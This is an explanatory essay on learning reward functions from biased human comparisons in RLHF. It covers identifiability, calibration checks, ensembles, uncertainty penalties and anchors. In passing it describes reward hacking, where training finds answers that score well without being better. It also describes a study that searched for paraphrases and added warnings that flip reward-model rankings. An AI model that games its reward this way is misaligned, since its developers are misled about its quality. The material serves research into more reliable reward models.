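An analyst who doesn't know what form the bias takes might try to learn the bias from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, which turns a reward into behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving through small grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping, and the other six were noisy versions of these.

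In the first method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then held the planner fixed and inferred the rewards of another 1,000 tasks. Measuring the length bias on verified tasks uses the same idea. The second method used no known rewards. It trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 tasks. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks to imitate a fixed kind of planner and left those networks unadjusted.

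They measured how much true reward an optimal agent would earn by following the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum:

| How the network obtained the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
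| Learned without known rewards or a sensible starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates in practice Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone doesn't separate the planner from the reward. The version in that row inferred rewards that were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour best, so a developer who judged the versions by their predictions would have chosen it. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% and 64% for the two successful methods.

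Shah and colleagues are pessimistic about learning planners because the network introduces errors. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning formula earned 98.1% of the maximum, and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too strong, since the formula was nearly correct for this demonstrator. The learned planner did much better than the formula when the assumed model was badly wrong. Over all 12 demonstrators, the formula averaged only 71.9%, and it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones.

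The experiment doesn't test transfer, because each simulated demonstrator used the same planner for every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect real people to have different biases on different tasks.

### Changing the assumed rationality of each choice

Another approach is to trust some choices less than others. In work from May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set the rationality parameter for that comparison:

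β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

D is the judged probability of bias, t is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls once D exceeds t. A low β reduces that choice's influence on the reward model.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they see. They set the training labels so that the biased answer won three times out of four. A language model trained in the usual way, with β fixed at 1, gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. This is far below the 25% of labels that were correct, because training on a reward favours whichever answer scores higher, and the majority of labels determines which one that is. With the adjusted β, the model was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

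Lowering β only when the rater chose the longer answer reduces the fitted length weight. If the developer instead lowered β to 0.5 for every comparison that differs in length, the weight would double from 0.8 to 1.6, because less rational raters would need a larger weight to produce the same 69% preference for longer answers. In the running example, the weight becomes exactly 0 when β is 62/138 (about 0.45) for choices of the longer answer and 1 for the others. If β is 0.2 for those choices, the weight becomes about −1.1, as if people disliked length.

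The correct value, 0.45, is exp(−0.8), so the developer must know the size of the bias to choose this value. Horter and colleagues get comparable information from validation questions with known answers, which they use to choose k and t, and from 20 labelled examples of each bias, which they use to reverse the judge's scores where it is systematically wrong.

The method also depends on the judge's ability to recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. A judge that shares the raters' preference for longer answers would probably miss that bias, and the developer would again need verified tasks to detect it.

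## Test the reported confidence and collect the missing feedback

A developer who has fitted reward weights also needs to know whether the reported standard errors are right. Some checks use only the comparisons already collected, but the most informative one requires tasks whose answers someone knows independently.

### Compare the posterior with the prior

If the data contain information about a weight, its posterior should be narrower than its prior. With prior standard deviations of 1, the 400 comparisons reduce the standard deviation to 0.16 for accuracy and 0.15 for length, and leave it at 1 for privacy.

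The developer should compare the prior and posterior standard deviations of combinations of weights as well as single ones. When the longer answer is always the more accurate one, the choices are informative about the sum of the two weights but not about their difference. The standard deviation of the sum falls from 1.41 to 0.14, while that of the difference stays at 1.41. The single weights don't reveal this, because the standard deviation of each falls from 1 to 0.71. With many weights, the developer can find such combinations by dividing each weight by its prior standard deviation and calculating the eigenvectors of the resulting posterior covariance matrix.

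If the posterior for a parameter is narrower than its prior even though the data contain no information about that parameter, as with the reactor parameter P1029, the developer should look for an error in the calculation. This check can't detect bias, because the posterior for length narrows to 0.15 whether raters value length or are only biased towards it.

### Change the priors and the choice model

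The developer can then refit the weights under other reasonable assumptions and see which conclusions change. Moving the centre of all three priors from 0 to 1 raises the accuracy estimate only from 0.98 to 1.00, but it raises the privacy estimate from 0 to 1. The score of the answer that is half a unit more accurate and one unit worse at protecting privacy then falls from about +0.5 to about −0.5, so the decision to prefer that answer came from the prior.

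Replacing the logistic formula with a normal curve changes the weights on accuracy and length to 0.62 and 0.50 because the unit of noise is different, but their ratio barely changes, from 1.25 to 1.24. If the developer instead assumes that raters guess at random in one in ten comparisons, the weights become 1.13 and 0.90, and the ratio is 1.26.

In both cases raters still seem to value length. Adding a bias term undermines that conclusion, since the length weight can then go from 0.80 (standard deviation 0.15) to 0.64 (standard deviation 0.90). The check works only if the developer tries an alternative model that changes the faulty assumption. Models without a bias term will agree about length however many the developer tries, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

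### Count how often the intervals contain the truth

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of datasets. A developer can't check this with real raters, because their true weights are unknown, but can check it with simulated ones. The developer picks true weights and a bias, generates 400 choices, fits the usual model, and records whether each interval contains the true weight. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true weight. With 1,000 repetitions, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

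For the length weight, whose true value is 0, a normal approximation gives the coverage without any simulation:

| Bias towards length | 200 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A bias of 0.2 means that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. This would be easy to overlook, but with 2,000 comparisons it makes nearly every interval wrong. The developer should simulate as many comparisons as the real dataset contains, because a method that looks acceptable on a small dataset can fail on a large one.

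Intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. The fit with a bias term gives an interval for length from −1.1 to 2.4, which contains the truth but leaves open whether raters want longer answers. Dividing each error by its reported standard deviation, as van Beek and colleagues did, also helps because it shows how far the intervals miss. But a simulation includes only the biases the developer thought of. It can show what a bias of 0.4 would do to the intervals, but not whether the raters have that bias.

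### Test against known answers

Engineers can sometimes calibrate a parameter whose value they already know. Jesus, Brommer and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Bayesian structural identification using temperature variation*, did this with a small aluminium bridge held at one end by springs. According to the supplier, the springs had a stiffness of 552 newtons per millimetre. Infrared heaters warmed the bridge while eleven gauges recorded strain, which is how much the metal stretched or shrank. The simulator assumed that the whole bridge was at one temperature, although the top was much hotter than the bottom, so the calibration included a discrepancy term. The researchers repeated it for all 55 pairs of gauges. Four of the results were:

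| Gauges | Estimated stiffness (standard deviation) | Distance from the truth in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| B and G | 532 (48) | 0.4 |
| G and I | 684 (51) | 2.6 |
| B and D | 395 (69) | 2.3 |
| I and K | 604 (168) | 0.3 |

The pair B and G and the pair G and I give about equally narrow posteriors, but the estimate from G and I is 24% too high. Thirteen pairs gave a standard deviation of 70 or less, and only six of their 95% intervals contain the true stiffness. Excluding the three pairs whose fits did not converge barely helps, as five of the remaining ten intervals contain it.

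The estimate from I and K is within 10% of the truth, but probably because the prior happened to be centred fairly near the right value, not because of the data. If the prior covered the range the researchers simulated, from 300 to 1,000, its mean was 650 and its standard deviation was 202. The measurements hardly changed it.

Jesus and colleagues conclude that the inference succeeded despite the simulator's substantial faults, but they chose gauges B and G partly because the resulting estimate was close to the known stiffness. Those gauges also gave the narrowest posterior, but it was only half a percent narrower than the next, which gave a stiffness of 687. The 55 calibrations are better evidence that narrow posteriors are often wrong than that the method finds the right value.

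The equivalent for rewards is a set of held-out tasks, not used to estimate the bias, for which someone has independently established which answer is better. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which one answer is a unit longer and, according to a fact-checker, half a unit less accurate. The ordinary fit gives the longer answer a lead of 0.3 and so ranks every pair wrongly. Raters choose the longer answer in these pairs 57% of the time.

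| Reward | Agreement with raters' choices | Agreement with the fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 57% | 0% |
| True weights | 43% | 100% |

No reward that treats these pairs alike could predict the raters better than the fitted one, and the true reward predicts them worse than a coin toss. A developer who chose between these two rewards by their accuracy on held-out choices would therefore choose the wrong one. That accuracy measures how well the reward and the bias together predict raters, so it is useful for finding overfitting or programming errors but doesn't validate the reward.

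Checking the reward against known answers validates it only for the features that vary in those answers. A reward that passes on factual questions could still put any weight on privacy.

### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

A neural reward model can have billions of parameters, so its posterior is too complex to compute exactly. A developer can approximate it with an ensemble by training several reward models on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting points, and treating the spread of their scores as the uncertainty.

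The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It uses the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the best fit, H, and treats the posterior as a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. For the running example, H is the Fisher information plus a term for the prior. For a whole network H would be far too large, so developers often apply the method to the final layer alone, which makes it a Bayesian last layer. The earlier layers turn an answer into a list of features, and the final layer computes their weighted sum. If Δ is the difference in these features between two answers, then:

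variance of the difference in reward = Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ

For two answers that differ by one unit of privacy, this gives a standard deviation of 1, which correctly shows that the data contain no information about privacy. For two answers that differ by one unit of length, it gives 0.15, even though the estimate of 0.8 is entirely bias.

An ensemble would not reveal the bias either. Ten models fitted to resampled versions of the comparisons would all have a length weight near 0.8, because they share the biased data. The comparisons never push the privacy weight in either direction, so each model keeps its random starting value and the weights differ. But if the developer penalises large weights, training moves every privacy weight to 0, and all ten models agree about a feature on which they have no data. Disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of scarce data, but agreement can result from a shared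 bias or a penalty on large weights as well as from good data.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a Bayesian last layer to choose which answers to compare. The reward model was built from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and another reward model took the place of human raters. For each prompt, the method drew weights from the posterior and picked the candidate answer that scored highest under them. It then picked a rival by mixing two rules, one favouring strong answers and the other favouring answers whose chance of winning was uncertain.

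With 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture was 59.7% accurate on test comparisons, averaged over three runs, compared with 56.1% when the program chose pairs at random. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the accuracies were 63.5% and 54.9%.

These gains could reduce labelling costs, but it isn't clear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to them. The best result in the larger experiment came from always choosing strong rivals, while always choosing uncertain ones gave 58.7%. Training adjusted about 6 million parameters, but the posterior covered only the roughly 500 in the final layer, so it ignored uncertainty about the rest. Cercola and colleagues measured accuracy but not coverage, so their experiment can't show whether the posterior had the right width.

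In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use one distribution for the randomness in people's judgements of an answer and another for the uncertainty about the reward weights. This distinction is useful because more comparisons reduce only the uncertainty about the weights. They also choose priors that favour rewards that depend on few features, expecting this to suppress superficial cues such as length. They report that the model is less prone to reward hacking, in which training finds answers that score highly without being better.

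A prior of this kind can remove cues that predict raters' choices poorly. In the running example, though, length predicts those choices so well that only an extremely strong prior would remove it.

### What uncertainty penalties assume

When a language model is in training, each of its answers needs a single score, even if the members of an ensemble disagree. Developers commonly use the members' average, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all of these rules from one formula:

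cautious score = −c × log(average of exp(−r/c))

Here r is the score from each member, and a smaller c means more caution. As c grows, the result approaches the average score, which is appropriate if the uncertainty doesn't matter. As c approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score, which suits a reward model that might be wrong in any direction. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to average − variance/(2c).

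Suppose eight of the ten members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| c | Cautious score | Average minus variance/2c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

With c at 0.2, the variance penalty gives the answer a score far below the lowest that any ensemble member gave it, because the members' scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, since a small ensemble provides little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

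They also stress that a penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty about the reward, and they cite earlier work that found ensemble members can share failures. The length bias is one such failure. With c at 1, the penalty only lowers the score for one unit of extra length from 0.80 to 0.79. It lowers the score for the answer that gains half a unit of accuracy and loses a unit of privacy from 0.5 to about 0, because the variance reflects the uncertainty in that case.

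### Reword the answers

Researchers can find some errors without known rewards. If someone rewords two answers without changing their meaning, the reward model should still rank them the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) describes a search for rewordings that reverse the ranking. The researchers tested four reward models, one of which earlier researchers had deliberately corrupted, on two datasets about harmlessness and truthfulness. They started with pairs that a model ranked correctly, found the words that most affected its scores, and had a language model paraphrase those words. They repeated this process until the ranking flipped.

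Another test added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. Without these additions, one model correctly preferred the statement that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776, to the answer "July 4, 1776". It preferred the wrong answer when the correct one ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the wrong one ended with an assurance that it was safe.

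This second test is weak evidence of instability because a warning changes the meaning, and a sensible reader might also trust the answer less after seeing one. The paraphrases are a fairer test, although some change the tone. One turned a calm remark about using alcohol to relax into "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The results show that such flips exist, but they don't measure how common flips are, because the researchers searched for them and then studied the pairs that had flipped.

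They also trained a correction to the scores, using a network that breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features. On the harmlessness data, the correction restored the right ranking for 81 to 100% of the pairs with added phrases, depending on the reward model, but for only 21 to 65% of the paraphrased pairs.

A developer can use the same idea to look for the length bias by adding a paragraph of filler to an answer. The filler should not raise the answer's score, but the fitted reward adds 0.8 for each unit of length. An ensemble would not have revealed this error. The test requires a judgement about which changes should make no difference, and a developer who thought that readers wanted the extra paragraph would not count the higher score as an error.

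### Decide what to measure next

More comparisons of the same kind reduce only part of the error. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove an error bound for rewards that depend on something hidden, such as a user's goals, which the analyst infers with a learned model. The sampling error vanishes as the number of comparisons grows, but the error from the learned model remains until the analyst improves that model. Their proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model given the true situation, so a rater's bias would add an error that the bound doesn't include.

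Calibrators face the same limit when they can't separate a parameter from the discrepancy. In *Improving Identifiability in Model Calibration Using Multiple Responses*, Arendt, Apley and colleagues (2012) proposed measuring more outputs that depend on the same parameters. They tried this on a simulated beam supported at each end, using two outputs that Rappel, Girolami and Beex (2022) describe as the displacement of the beam's centre line and the strain at its centre. A wrong parameter value might match the displacement with a plausible discrepancy but need an implausible one to match the strain. Measuring both outputs can then rule out values that one alone would allow.

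The bridge experiment shows that not every extra output helps, so it is useful to predict the benefit of a measurement before making it. In *A Preposterior Analysis to Predict Identifiability in Experimental Calibration of Computer Models*, Arendt, Apley and Chen (2016) developed a way to do this after running the simulator but before doing the physical experiment. The general procedure is to draw parameter values from the prior, simulate the data that the planned experiment would produce, and calculate the posterior. Averaging the posterior variance over many draws predicts how precise the estimates will be. In their examples, the prediction was reasonably close to the precision they later obtained. A handbook chapter, *Multi-response Approach to Improving Identifiability in Model Calibration*, uses the method to choose which outputs to measure, and gives a version based on Fisher information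 that needs less computation.

The same calculation works for comparisons, and the developer can do it before asking raters for more. Suppose the developer can collect 50 more comparisons, and the privacy weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight's predicted standard deviation falls to about 0.3 if the answers in each new pair differ by one unit of privacy, but stays at 1 if they differ only in length.

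The estimate of the privacy weight is slightly less precise than predicted. The true weight of 2 is large for this prior, and raters choose the more private answer 88% of the time, which makes each choice less informative. The 50 comparisons alone give a standard error of about 0.44, and combining them with the prior gives about 0.37. This is still precise enough to settle the earlier decision, because the answer that gains half a unit of accuracy and loses a unit of privacy now has an estimated score of −1.5, more than three standard errors below zero.

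The developer can get a better estimate by asking raters to choose between privacy and accuracy. If one answer is a unit better at protecting privacy and a unit less accurate, raters choose it 73% of the time. These choices are more informative, and the existing 200 comparisons already determine the accuracy weight fairly well. With the same number of new comparisons, the standard error for privacy falls from 0.44 to 0.36.

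Like the Fisher information, these predictions assume that the choice model is right. If raters overreact to privacy leaks, the new comparisons determine the sum of the privacy weight and the overreaction, and the predicted precision applies to that sum.

### Observe other environments and ask for absolute judgements

For behaviour over many steps, the missing data may be the same person's behaviour in a different environment. The two drivers in the earlier example use a road that is clear half the time equally often, but not one that is clear 90% of the time. If an observer learns from one driver's choices that the two roads are worth 1 and 3.4, compared with a route worth 0, the rewards for a clear road, a, and a jammed one, b, satisfy:

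0.5a + 0.5b = 1

0.9a + 0.1b = 3.4

The only solution is a = 4 and b = −2, which rules out the driver who gets 1 whether the road is clear or jammed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for rewards that depend on the current state and action. If a person follows the Boltzmann model, their behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who find that extra environments don't help when the process that turns rewards into behaviour is unknown. The observer of the two roads therefore has to assume that the driver makes decisions the same way on both, and that the model of those decisions is correct.

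Comparisons between two answers can't show whether the better one is good enough to give. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) proposes supplying this information with absolute judgements, called anchors. In the paper's model, people's evaluations of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ from answer to answer. Adding a constant to every r leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, and so does doubling every r and every s.

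Two questions about each answer remove the ambiguity: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, and whether it exceeds a high one. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the standard normal distribution reaches the proportions answering yes. Then:

s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = low threshold + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people put an answer above 0 and 16% put it above 2, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the proportions are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

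Fang and colleagues tested the method with Llama models. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,000 comparisons, anchors raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark to between 78 and 82%, depending on where the anchor labels came from, compared with 72% for the Bradley-Terry model and 73% for the normal model without anchors. On another benchmark, PPE-P, one version with anchors scored lower than Bradley-Terry after the same training, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

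Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra knowledge in the anchor labels, not from solving the identification problem. The labels came from a strong existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the competing methods received no labels from these sources. Anchors can also be biased. If the judges favour long answers, long answers will pass both thresholds too often.

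### When a second source helps against bias

Suppose the developer hires a second group of raters for another 200 length comparisons. If they share the first group's bias, the combined estimate of the length weight stays at the wrong value of 0.80, but its standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.11, which makes the developer more confident in it.

If the second group has no bias, its estimate will be about 0. The two estimates then differ by almost four standard errors, so the developer can see that at least one group is biased. The comparisons can't show which one, and averaging the two estimates would still give a length weight of almost 0.4.

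The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the biases are correlated. Suppose each group's bias has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the developer has so many comparisons that sampling error is negligible. Averaging reduces the typical error to 0.57 if the biases are independent and to 0.69 if their correlation is 0.5. If the biases are identical, the error stays at 0.8.

A second source with the same bias as the first can still be useful if the reward affects the two differently. The verified tasks helped because they contained the same bias as the ordinary comparisons but no reward for length, so the developer could subtract one from the other. Averaging the two sources would have left half the length weight mixed with the full bias. The developer therefore has to know something about how a second source's errors arise before choosing it. A language model trained on the first group's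 comparisons would be a poor choice for averaging, since it has probably learned their preference for length. A fact-checker who counts errors against a reference would be better, at least for accuracy, because the count doesn't depend on how impressive a long answer looks.
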